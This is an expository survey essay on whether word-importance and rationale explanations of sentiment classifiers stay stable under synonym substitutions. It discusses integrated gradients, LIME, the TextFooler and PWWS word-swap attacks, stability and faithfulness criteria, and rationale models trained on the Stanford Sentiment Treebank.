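# Do rationale explanations of sentiment classifiers stay stable under meaning-preserving word substitutions?

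## Rationales, word swaps and the four possible outcomes

A sentiment classifier assigns a label such as "positive" or "negative" to a piece of text, often a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and are hard to interpret directly, so researchers attach explanations to the labels. For text, the usual explanation is a *highlight*, the few words that supposedly mattered most. A simple way to check a highlight is to replace one word with a synonym and see whether the highlight stays where it was.

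Here is a one-line review from Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, in the lower-case form that such datasets use:

> jacquot 's tosca is a **treat**

One of their classifiers labels the review positive, and "treat" comes out as its most important word. That is a satisfying *rationale*, meaning a subset of the input words offered as the reason for a prediction. An automatic synonym finder then replaces "treat" with "cure". The classifier still answers "positive", but its most important word is now "is". Nobody would call a review favourable because it contains the word "is". (Nor, admittedly, would many people accept "cure" as a synonym of "treat" in this sentence.)

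### Where the highlights come from

A *rationale model* produces its rationale before predicting the label. Its *selector* picks words from the review, and its classifier predicts the label from those words only. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, trained two such models whose selectors passed on roughly a quarter of the words. Many researchers treat the selected words as the explanation by definition because the classifier receives no others, but Zheng and colleagues dispute that inference.

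Other highlights come from a *word-importance method*, which scores how much each word contributed to a trained model's prediction. The highest-scoring words become the highlight. Four such methods recur in the experiments.

*Integrated gradients* starts from a neutral reference input, such as a blank text, and moves in small steps towards the real review. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how fast the model's score for the label changes as the numbers that represent a word change. Adding up these measurements along the path gives each word a share of the difference in score between the reference input and the review.

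*LIME* makes many altered copies of the review and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to those outputs, with one weight per word, and uses the weights as importance scores. The method needs no access to the model's internals.

*Leave-one-out* is the simplest of the four. It deletes one word at a time and measures how much the score for the predicted label falls. If deleting "treat" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60, then "treat" scores 0.35. A close variant replaces the word with a placeholder. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) call this occlusion in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*.

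*Attention* is a component of many neural networks that gives each position in the text a weight and mixes information from the positions in proportion to those weights. The largest weights provide a ready-made but doubtful highlight of the words behind a prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, cite several studies which found that attention weights do not generally show what drove a prediction. They suspect that the weights mislead because the representation at each position already carries information from the surrounding words.

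That doubt about attention concerns *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two apart. To show how far they can diverge, they describe a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because they would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, even though no highlight would have anything to do with how the model reached its answer.

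In the example above, "treat" is the more plausible highlight, but not necessarily the more faithful one. The model may have relied on "is" after the swap, in which case the odd-looking highlight accurately reflects odd behaviour. DeYoung and colleagues supply film reviews in which human annotators marked the words that support the label, but comparing a highlight with those marks tests only its plausibility.

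A third property is *stability*, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

### The reviews

Many of the experiments use the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). It contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. A parser broke the sentences into 215,154 phrases, and three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The raters mostly left the slider at one of a few marked positions, so five classes capture most of the variation in their ratings.

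The dataset comes in two forms. The five-label form, SST-5, keeps the whole scale, which *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019) numbers from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). The two-label form, SST-2, drops the neutral sentences and merges the rest into "negative" and "positive". It has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

The choice between SST-2 and SST-5 affects what a changed prediction means. On SST-2 a changed label always reverses the sentiment, while on SST-5 it may only move from "positive" to "very positive", which most readers would hardly notice. Five labels are also much harder to predict correctly. The best network of Socher and colleagues reached 85.4% accuracy on whole sentences with two labels and 45.7% with five. Zheng and colleagues use SST-5, while Chen and Ji, as well as Yin and colleagues, use SST-2, so their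 rates of change are not directly comparable.

### How to make a word swap

A *word swap* replaces a word with a synonym or near-synonym meant to preserve the meaning. Candidate replacements come from three sources.

The oldest source of substitutes is a synonym list, usually WordNet, a large English database that groups words by meaning. A program can also look for a word's neighbours among word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Antonyms appear in similar contexts, as Socher and colleagues point out, so "good" and "bad" can be neighbours in ordinary embeddings. Careful researchers therefore use embeddings adjusted to favour synonyms. The last option is a masked language model such as BERT, a network trained to fill in blanked-out words. It produces words that fit the sentence, but "bad" fits "the film was ___" as well as "good" does.

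Zheng and colleagues combine two of these sources. They blank out one noun, verb or adjective, use BERT to generate 30 proposals, and discard the attempt if none of the proposals matches a WordNet synonym of the original word. Otherwise they use BERT's top-ranked proposal. The resulting changes are mild. For example, "piece" becomes "slice" in "a pleasurably jacked-up piece of action moviemaking". Separate evidence is needed to establish whether such swaps keep the meaning.

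Their procedure picks the replacement without querying the sentiment model, so the swap is random in the sense that any effect on the label is accidental. An adversarial attack instead queries the model repeatedly to find a swap that makes it fail. Two such attacks appear throughout this literature.

TextFooler is the work of Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It proceeds as follows:

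1. Delete each word in turn, and rank the words by how much the model's score for the label depends on them. Skip function words such as "the" and "when".
2. For the top word, collect up to 50 embedding neighbours above a similarity threshold, and keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Try each candidate in the sentence, and reject it if a separate program judges the new sentence too far in meaning from the old one.
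4. If any remaining candidate flips the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stop. If none does, make the swap that lowers the model's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

PWWS, short for "probability weighted word saliency", takes its candidates from WordNet. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, first find, for each word $w_i$, the synonym that most reduces the probability of the correct label. Call that reduction $\Delta P_i$. They also compute the word's saliency $S_i$, the fall in probability when an "unknown" marker takes the word's place. The order of replacement follows the score

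$$H_i = \mathrm{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$$

where the softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. A word therefore goes early if the model depends on it and if it also has a damaging synonym. The program makes swaps in this order until the label changes.

Swapping one word can flip a classifier's prediction. In an example from Ren and colleagues, their classifier labeled a review beginning "Ah man this movie was funny as hell" positive with 96.72% confidence. After "laughable" replaced "funny", it labeled the review negative with 74.78% confidence.

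The search strongly affects how often labels change. Jin and colleagues' full attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they picked the words to replace at random, but replaced the same proportion and still searched among the synonyms, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Ren and colleagues ran a tougher comparison on IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews, with a network that scored 86.55%. Their random baseline kept swapping arbitrary synonyms until the label changed, which left accuracy at 45.36% after replacing 22% of the words. Their PWWS attack lowered accuracy to 5.50% and replaced under 4% of the words.

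Searched and random swaps also differ in which words they change, and this matters more for explanations than for accuracy. Step 1 of TextFooler is leave-one-out, and the saliency in PWWS is the variant with a placeholder. Both attacks therefore target the words that a word-importance method would tend to highlight, while a random swap often changes a word like "piece", which no highlight would include. Results about searched swaps may therefore not apply to ordinary rewording, or vice versa.

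### The four outcomes

Each swap produces a pair of texts, the original and the swapped version. If the model gives both the same label, they form an *unchanged-prediction pair*; otherwise, they form a *changed-prediction pair*. In either case, the explanation may stay the same or change. The letters in the table refer to three models that Chen and Ji use to illustrate the possibilities.

| | Explanation unchanged | Explanation changed |
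|---|---|---|
| **Prediction unchanged** | Same label, same highlight (model C) | Same label, different highlight (model B) |
| **Prediction changed** | New label, same highlight ("bad" to "wicked", below) | New label, different highlight (model A) |

The term "same highlight" needs a definition that allows for the swap, because the word itself changes. Chen and Ji sensibly count a synonym as equal to the word it replaced. If "treat" is the top word before the swap and "cure" is the top word after it, the explanation has not changed.

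Their illustration compares a positive review with a version that has synonyms swapped in. The highlights come from integrated gradients. Model A's label flips, and its highlight changes completely. Model B labels both versions correctly, so it would pass an accuracy test, but its highlight moves from "clever", a word of praise, to "cinema", which expresses no opinion. Model C keeps both the label and the highlight.

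Chen and Ji think model B's shift is worrying even though the label was right, and they support this with a second, negative review in which the swap turns "dull" into "pesky". Model B does not give "pesky" the importance it gave "dull", relies on "cinema" again, and gets the label wrong. They interpret the earlier shift in the highlight as an early sign of a weakness in the model. But this interpretation assumes that the highlights accurately show what the model relies on. Chen and Ji expressly set aside whether integrated gradients is reliable, and the shift from "clever" to "cinema" could in principle be an error of the method.

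The remaining outcome, a new label with the same highlight, also occurs. The nearest case in Chen and Ji's paper is the phrase "a very bad sign", which one of their networks labels negative. Replacing "bad" with "wicked" changes the label to positive, and Chen and Ji report that the network gave the two words opposite polarities. This suggests that the decisive word is in the same position both times but pushes the label in opposite directions, though that is an inference from their remark and not a claim of theirs. A highlight that uses different colours for positive and negative contributions would visibly change, while one that only marks important words would look the same.

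The table also classes each explanation as either changed or unchanged, although the amount of change varies. Researchers mostly measure it with three quantities. *Top-k overlap* is the share of the k most important words that two explanations have in common. The *top-word change rate* is the share of text pairs whose most important word differs after the swap. *Kendall's tau* compares two complete rankings. To calculate it, researchers count the word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the number they put in opposite orders, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. It ranges from -1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

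These measures can give different results for the same pair of texts. If the ranking "treat, is, tosca" becomes "is, cure, tosca", the top word has changed, but the top two overlap completely and tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Someone who reports only one of these measures could call the explanation stable or unstable depending on which one they choose.

Most studies of stability discard pairs in which the prediction changes, which make up the bottom row of the table. Zheng and colleagues analyse only the swaps that leave the label unchanged, because they expect the rationale to stay the same in those cases. Yin and colleagues also require that the model's score for the label move by no more than a small fixed amount, so a fall in confidence can disqualify a swap even if the label stays the same. Within that limit, they search for the swaps that disturb the importance ranking most. Both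 analyses would exclude a swap like "funny" to "laughable", which overturns the label.

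## Should an explanation stay with the meaning or follow the model?

When "cure" replaced "treat" in the review of *Tosca*, the label stayed positive but the explanation's top word became "is". Whether that change is a mistake depends on what an explanation should track. On the *meaning view*, texts that mean the same thing should get the same explanation. On the *model view*, an explanation should describe the model, so if the model processes the two texts differently, their explanations should differ too.

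### Same meaning, same explanation

Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, apply the meaning view to film reviews. If "resplendent" replaces "gorgeous" in "a gorgeous, high-spirited musical" and the classifier still predicts "positive", they expect a robust explanation to be "invariant". They hold the label fixed so that a shift in the highlighted words is not just a side effect of a changed prediction.

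The demand that explanations stay stable across similar inputs predates its use on text. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two arguments for it. First, an explanation is valid around an input only if it stays roughly constant near that input. Second, people may want to use an explanation as a simple stand-in for the complicated model, which works only if the explanation also holds for neighbouring inputs.

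The second argument is the stronger one for sentiment classifiers. Suppose a user learns that a classifier labeled a review positive because of the word "clever". The user will expect "ingenious" to work the same way in the next review. If the explanation for that review highlights "cinema" instead, the user has learned nothing from the first explanation that carries over, and cannot rely on it when a reviewer picks a synonym.

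Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, make the same point with a medical example. A doctor who learns that a program called a tissue image malignant because of one region may choose the biopsy site accordingly. The program also labels an identical-looking image malignant, but its explanation points to a different region. Both labels are correct, but the doctor can't tell which region should guide the biopsy, and someone who altered the image on purpose could harm the patient. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) says more generally that people expect the important factors to be similar for similar data.

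To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a notion from calculus, Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function's output can change relative to its input. Their function $f$ is the explanation method, which turns an input into a list of importance scores. It is locally Lipschitz if, within some distance of each input $x_0$, there is a number $L$ such that $\|f(x) - f(x_0)\| \le L\|x - x_0\|$. A small $L$ means a stable explanation. Since nobody knows $L$ in advance, they estimate it for each input $x_i$:

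$$\hat{L}(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2}$$

Here $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ contains every input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x_i$. For each neighbour $x_j$, the numerator is the distance between the two lists of scores and the denominator is the distance between the two inputs. The estimate is the largest ratio a search finds, so it describes the worst neighbour found rather than a typical one. For example, if two inputs are 0.1 apart and the scores of three words move from (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.6), the numerator is about 0.71 and the ratio is about 7. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not say what value counts as good and use the estimate only to compare methods.

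The formula suits images better than text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. For such data they offer a weaker version that takes the neighbours from an existing set of examples. This hardly helps with word swaps, since a collection of reviews rarely contains two sentences that differ only by a synonym. Researchers have to make the neighbours themselves and decide how far apart words such as "treat" and "cure" are.

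Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want stability under changes too subtle to alter the prediction much, but the formula does not include the prediction. As written, it would also penalise an explanation that changed because the label did. Other statements of the meaning view include the restriction. For instance, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) requires similar explanations at nearby points "with similar labels".

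The best-known demonstrations of instability use images and show explanations changing while the prediction stays the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found two nearly indistinguishable photographs of a dog that a network labelled "bull mastiff" with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, yet the explanations differed markedly. Ghorbani and colleagues tested three gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, on 512 photographs. Even when they added random noise, rather than changes an attacker had chosen to disrupt the explanation, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average.

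### An explanation reports on the model

Those experiments show that the explanations changed, but not that the change was an error. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion. A gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one input, and after the noise is added, it correctly measures the sensitivity at a different input. They attribute the difference between the two explanations to the fragility of the network itself.

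An explanation can change even when the label does not. A neural network's boundary between "positive" and "negative" inputs consists of many nearly straight pieces that meet at corners. Near a corner, a small change to the input can turn the gradient sharply without crossing the boundary. The label then stays the same, but a different feature can matter most. A linear model's boundary has no corners, and its gradient is the same everywhere. This fits a small comparison by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, in which LIME gave stable explanations of a linear classifier and unstable ones of a two-layer neural network.

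The model view needs some way to connect reasoning, which nobody can observe directly, with behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg collected three assumptions that researchers use for this purpose, often without stating them:

- **The Model Assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
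- **The Prediction Assumption.** Given similar inputs, "the model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar." A method that gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs is therefore unfaithful.
- **The Linearity Assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and their contributions are independent. Without something like this, a highlight could not be faithful at all.

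Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse any of the three assumptions and leave their merit to later discussion. The Linearity Assumption is the easiest to doubt. Atmakuri and colleagues point to the sentence "I am not unhappy", which their classifier labels positive. The word "not" makes the sentence positive, yet integrated gradients gives that word very little weight.

The Prediction Assumption is the one that matters for word swaps, and its "if and only if" contains two claims. The first is that similar decisions on similar inputs imply similar reasoning. If so, an explanation that changes while the label stays the same is wrong about the reasoning. The second is that similar reasoning implies similar decisions, so different decisions imply different reasoning. If so, an explanation that stays the same while the label changes leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that explanations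 should be similar for similar decisions and dissimilar for dissimilar ones.

They also describe Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's stability requirement as a direct consequence of the Prediction Assumption. So even someone who cares only about the model has a reason to demand stability, as long as the same label implies the same reasoning.

### One label, two routes

In principle, a faithful explanation may have to change when a word is replaced by a near-synonym, even if the label stays the same. Consider a simple classifier that labels a review "positive" if it contains "clever" and, only if it doesn't, checks for "cinema", which also makes the label "positive". It labels "a clever piece of cinema" using the first rule and "an ingenious piece of cinema" using the second. The meaning has barely changed, but a faithful explanation must move from "clever" to "cinema". Chen and Ji describe the same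 shift in their model B, though in that case the model's reasoning is inferred from the highlighted words.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, turned this possibility into a general objection to stability tests. A changed explanation may mean that the method is unreliable or that the model's reasoning has changed, and the tests cannot show which. They add that an unchanged label is very weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. With two labels, even random reasoning would produce the same answer half the time. (With the five labels of SST-5, it would be a fifth of the time if all were equally likely.) People tend to reason the same way about two sentences with the same meaning, but the success of adversarial attacks suggests that neural networks often do not.

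To test the objection, Ju and colleagues needed to detect a change in reasoning without using word-importance methods, whose reliability was in dispute. They chose a rationale model whose selector passed about 20% of the words in an SST-2 sentence to the classifier. If the selected words changed completely, the classifier was working from different information.

They then altered the TextFooler attack to search for synonyms that made the new selection overlap as little as possible with the old one, rather than synonyms that flipped the label. The label had to stay the same, so all of this evidence concerns pairs with unchanged predictions. They measured overlap with the F1 score, which is 0 when two selections share no words and 1 when they are identical, and counted a synonym as equal to the word it replaced.

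| Share of words swapped | Average overlap (F1) | Sentences with no overlap at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 31.8% |
| 20% | 0.18 | 50.5% |

These overlaps are very low. An SST-2 sentence averages about 19 words, so the selector picks about four. Two random selections of four words from 19 would have an average F1 of about 0.21 and would share no words about 35% of the time. So with a fifth of the words swapped, the new selection overlapped with the old one about as little as a random selection would.

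This is good evidence that a trained model can reach the same label in two ways, but weaker evidence that models commonly do. The search looked for the worst swaps it could find, and random synonyms might do much less damage. An ordinary classifier also receives every word, so it need not switch as abruptly as a model with a selector. Ju and colleagues note that similar selections are necessary but not sufficient for similar reasoning, so a high overlap would not have shown that the reasoning stayed the same.

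Still, a failure in one direction is enough to damage the Prediction Assumption. If "similar decisions" means only "the same label", then similar decisions do not imply similar reasoning. A defender could reply that sharing a label was never enough to make two decisions similar.

### Similar according to the model

Yin and colleagues use a tighter reading in their stability criterion. They hold that a faithful explanation should not rank the words very differently for "two input points that the model finds similar". For a review $x$, they look for the altered review $\tilde{x}$ that solves

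$$\arg\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathcal{D}\big(m(x), m(\tilde{x})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |s_y(e(x)) - s_y(e(\tilde{x}))| \le \tau, \quad \|x - \tilde{x}\|_0 \le k$$

The formula's last condition allows at most $k$ words to differ, and each replacement must come from a list of synonyms. In the middle condition, $e$ turns words into embeddings and $s_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to its original label $y$. That probability may change by at most $\tau$, a threshold unrelated to Kendall's tau. Among the reviews that meet both conditions, the search looks for the one with the largest difference $\mathcal{D}$ between the old importance ranking $m(x)$ and the new one $m(\tilde{x})$.

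The experiments use $k = 4$, with $\tau = 0.1$ for BERT and $0.2$ for a smaller network. Checking every combination of synonyms would take too long, so the program starts with the most important word, picks the synonym that changes the ranking most, and moves down the list until it reaches one of the limits. The final score is Spearman's rank correlation, which also measures agreement between rankings on a scale from -1 to 1. A high score means that even the worst swaps found left the ranking largely intact.

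This criterion counts two texts as similar if the model gives them similar probabilities. The synonym list is meant to keep the texts similar for a reader too, but the model's probability is the only check on the finished sentence. One published example turns "a film well worth seeing" into "a films well worth staring". No reader would accept that as a paraphrase, but the pair qualifies because BERT's probability did not change to two decimal places. The correlation between the rankings from one gradient-based method fell to 0.346.

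Conversely, the condition on $\tau$ excludes swaps that a reader would hardly notice but that change the model's prediction. With two labels and a limit of 0.1, the label can flip only if the model gave its original answer a probability of at most about 0.6. The criterion excludes all other pairs in which the prediction changes. A classifier could therefore change its label on half of the synonym swaps and still receive excellent stability scores on the rest.

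The limit on the probability answers only part of Ju and colleagues' objection. Random reasoning would rarely reproduce a probability to within 0.1, but the rule-based classifier above could report 95% confidence whichever rule it used. Yin and colleagues concede that a low score may be due to either the model or the explanation method, and that it takes further analysis to find out which.

A high stability score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either, although *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues, citing Yin and colleagues, that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones. A method that always ranked the words from left to right would be perfectly stable under word swaps but would reveal nothing about the model. More realistic methods can also gain stability from their own design. SmoothGrad averages the importance scores over many noisy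 copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most $\nabla f_{\max}/(2\sigma)$, where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the size of the model's steepest gradient and $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise. Doubling the noise halves this limit without any change to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly regard the Prediction Assumption as more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it.

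### Verdicts on the four outcomes

The meaning view usually applies only when the predictions are similar, so it doesn't constrain the explanation once the label changes. With this restriction, the two views compare as follows.

| Outcome of the swap | Meaning view | Model view |
|---|---|---|
| Same label, same explanation | No complaint | No complaint, unless the reasoning changed unnoticed |
| Same label, different explanation | The explanation is unreliable | Right if the reasoning changed, wrong if it did not |
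| New label, same explanation | No complaint | Suspicious: the explanation may have missed a change |
| New label, different explanation | No complaint about the explanation | Expected |

When the label changes, the classifier is at fault on both views, because at least one of the labels is wrong if the two texts mean the same. Someone who held the meaning view without the restriction would want the explanation to stay the same even then. It is hard to see what such an explanation would explain, since it would have to support "positive" for one text and "negative" for the other.

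The views disagree in the two middle rows. When the label stays the same but the explanation changes, the experiment by Ju and colleagues favours the view that explanations should follow the model, because the change may accurately reflect how the model reached the label. But defending an unstable method this way requires separate evidence that the model reached the label differently. Without that evidence, a defender of integrated gradients could blame the model for every odd highlight, which would make the method impossible to criticise.

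Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, argue most firmly that an explanation should follow the model when the label changes. They take pairs of texts that are similar enough by some measure but receive different labels, and argue that the model's reasoning about them is "bound to differ". A faithful explanation should therefore change too, and they treat a large change as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also criticise the assumption that similar inputs with similar outputs deserve similar explanations, so in effect they reject one half of the Prediction Assumption while relying on the other.

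An explanation can stay the same and still be faithful to the model when a word substitution flips the label. Suppose a classifier adds up word scores and labels a review positive when the total is above zero. In one review, "funny" contributes +1.2, "slow" −0.7 and "long" −0.4, for a total of +0.1. If "amusing" replaces "funny" and contributes only +1.0, the total is −0.1 and the label flips. The classifier computed the label the same way both times, with one score slightly smaller. The contributions also keep the same order by size, so an unchanged highlight would be faithful.

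However, if words are ranked by how much each supports the predicted label, the order reverses exactly, from "funny", "long", "slow" before the swap to "slow", "long", "amusing" after it. The same arithmetic can therefore give either the greatest possible stability or the least, depending on whether the explanation shows how much a word mattered or which label it favoured. Manna and Sett exclude the narrowest flips by keeping only swapped texts whose new label has a probability above 70%, which makes a real change in reasoning more likely but does not guarantee one.

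Part of the disagreement comes from wanting explanations for different purposes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether explanations should be robust when the model is not, and doubt that there is one absolute answer. Someone debugging a classifier wants an exact trace from output to input, including any accidental reliance on "is" or "cinema". Someone who wants to learn what makes reviews favourable needs the factors the model uses consistently, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation for this purpose may even have to be more robust than the model. But such an explanation describes the model's behaviour across a neighbourhood of texts, so it can be false for a particular prediction.

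A user who has to act on single predictions is in a harder position, because even an accurate explanation of erratic reasoning gives them nothing to rely on. Chen and Ji argue that the classifier, rather than the explanation, should be made stable, so that it gives the same predictions for the same reasons. During training, they penalise any difference in importance between a word and the synonym that replaces it. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) also link stability to the model, concluding from theory that models whose output varies smoothly around an input lend themselves to stable explanations. If a classifier did keep its reasons after a synonym substitution, an explanation that stayed with the meaning and one that followed the model would give the same highlight.

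## Does a rationale model explain itself by construction?

When the top word under integrated gradients changes from "treat" to "is", the highlight alone doesn't show whether the model or the method is at fault. Rationale models seem to avoid this problem because their classifier receives only the selected words. A changed rationale therefore means a changed input, and there is no separate measurement that can go wrong. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) makes the usual claim for this design, that it ensures "the selected words were responsible for the classification".

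The design also helps with debugging because, unlike an ordinary classifier, it separates selecting words from predicting the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that a developer can check whether a wrong label came from selecting the wrong words or from misinterpreting the right ones.

### How the two parts learn together

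Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Their model handles a review in three steps:

1. The selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of selection.
2. It draws a 0 or a 1 for each word from those probabilities. The resulting string of zeros and ones is $z$.
3. The classifier receives the words marked 1 and makes its prediction from them.

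After training, the selector normally takes the more probable option for each word instead of drawing at random, so the same review always gets the same rationale.

Nobody shows the selector which words to pick. The training data contain only reviews $x$ and their ratings $y$, and both networks learn by reducing a single cost:

$$\mathrm{cost}(z, x, y) = \|c(z, x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

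Here $c(z,x)$ is the classifier's prediction from the selected words, so the first term is the prediction error. (Lei and colleagues predicted numerical ratings. Models that predict labels replace the squared error with a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability.) The second term counts the selected words. The third counts the switches between selected and unselected words, which penalizes scattered selections. In a six-word review, the selections 011000 and 010010 both contain two words, but the first has two switches and the second has four. The developer sets $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to control how much brevity and continuity matter.

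Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and taste. Of the words it selected to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% of the words selected using attention weights. This is good evidence that the rationales are plausible, but it doesn't show how the classifier used the words.

Neural networks learn in small steps, and each step requires knowing how a tiny change in the network affects the loss. This is difficult here because a tiny change in a selection probability usually leaves $z$ unchanged, so the loss for that selection doesn't change either. The average loss over all possible selections does change smoothly, but computing it directly for a 19-word sentence means evaluating $2^{19}$, or 524,288, selections.

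*Policy gradient*, the solution of Lei and colleagues, estimates the average from a few random selections. If $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of a selection and $\theta$ stands for the selector's adjustable numbers, the gradient of the average cost is

$$\sum_z \mathrm{cost}(z)\, \nabla_\theta\, p(z \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{cost}(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z \mid x)\big]$$

The two sides are equal because $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. The right-hand side is again an average over selections, so a few samples can approximate it. In effect, training makes low-loss selections more probable and high-loss ones less so. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that the difficulty of training this way can make selectors choose words known to have no influence on the label.

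*Continuous relaxation* avoids the all-or-nothing choice. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) multiply each word's embedding by a weight between 0 and 1. To produce the weight, they draw a number between 0 and 1 from a distribution whose shape the selector controls. They then stretch the range, for instance to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With that range, a draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, a draw of 0.95 becomes 1, and a draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Many words drop out completely, while gradients can pass through the values in between.

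Their method also lets the developer set a target share of words to select. On SST-5, it reached 45.8% accuracy with about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for a policy-gradient model and 47.4% for a network that used the full text. Zheng and colleagues trained one model of each kind for their word-swap experiments.

### What hard selection guarantees

Selection is *hard* if every word is either fully selected or fully left out. Let $s(x)$ be the selection for a review $x$ and $s(x) \odot x$ the review with all unselected words blanked out. The predicted label is $c(s(x) \odot x)$.

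Suppose a swap replaces one unselected word, turning $x$ into $\tilde{x}$, and the selection stays the same. The two reviews differ only at a position that the selector blanks out both times, so $s(\tilde{x}) \odot \tilde{x} = s(x) \odot x$. The classifier receives identical input and must give the same label. So **a swap can change the label only if it replaces a selected word or changes the selection**.

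This guarantee applies to pairs in which the prediction changes. With hard selection, the label can change while the highlight stays the same only if the swapped word was part of the rationale, as "bad" might be when "wicked" replaces it. A list of the top words from LIME or integrated gradients has no such guarantee, because the model also uses words outside the list.

For unchanged-prediction pairs, the design guarantees nothing about the rationale, which often changed completely in the experiment by Ju and colleagues.

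The guarantee is also narrower than some descriptions of it, because it covers only the classifier and not the whole model. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, credit rationale models with a "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. But the selector reads every word, so replacing an unselected word can change the selection and, through it, the label.

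Continuous relaxation breaks even the narrow guarantee. Bastings and colleagues also allow weights between 0 and 1 after training, whenever such a value is more probable than exactly 0 or exactly 1. Zheng and colleagues count every word with a non-zero weight as selected, so the highlight can stay the same while the weights change. Suppose a simple classifier scores "clever" +2 and "dull" −1, multiplies each score by the word's weight, and adds the results. With weights of 0.9 and 1, the total is +0.8 and the label is positive. If a swap elsewhere in the review lowers the weight of "clever" to 0.4, the total falls to −0.2 and the label flips, even though the same two words remain highlighted and neither was swapped. Shading each word according to its weight would make the change visible.

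### One word for positive, two for negative

Zheng and colleagues accept that the rationale causes the classifier's prediction, but they deny that this makes it an explanation. Their counterexample is a rationale model for two-label sentiment, built as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier $c'$ that reads the whole review.
2. Build a selector $s'$ that passes on the first word of the review if $c'$ predicts "positive" and the first two words if it predicts "negative".
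3. Train a final classifier $c$ to reproduce the prediction of $c'$ from the words it receives.

For the positive review "jacquot 's tosca is a treat", the rationale is "jacquot". If $c'$ had predicted "negative", the rationale would have been "jacquot 's". The final classifier only has to count the words in the rationale, so the complete model can be as accurate as $c'$. The selection is hard and the guarantee holds, but the rationale doesn't explain why the review is positive.

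This model would also do very well in a word-swap test. As long as the label stays the same, the selector picks the same positions, so the rationale is perfectly stable. Whenever the label changes, the number of selected words changes too, as it should under the model view. A worthless explanation can therefore produce the right result in every case that matters under the two views.

A small modification gives the opposite result. Suppose the selector passes on one arbitrary word for "positive" and two for "negative", and which words it picks depends on the exact wording of the review. Substituting a synonym in a positive review could then change the whole rationale, while the final classifier would still count one word and predict "positive". This weakens what Ju and colleagues inferred from such complete changes, because the classifier would still be using the same information, the number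 of words.

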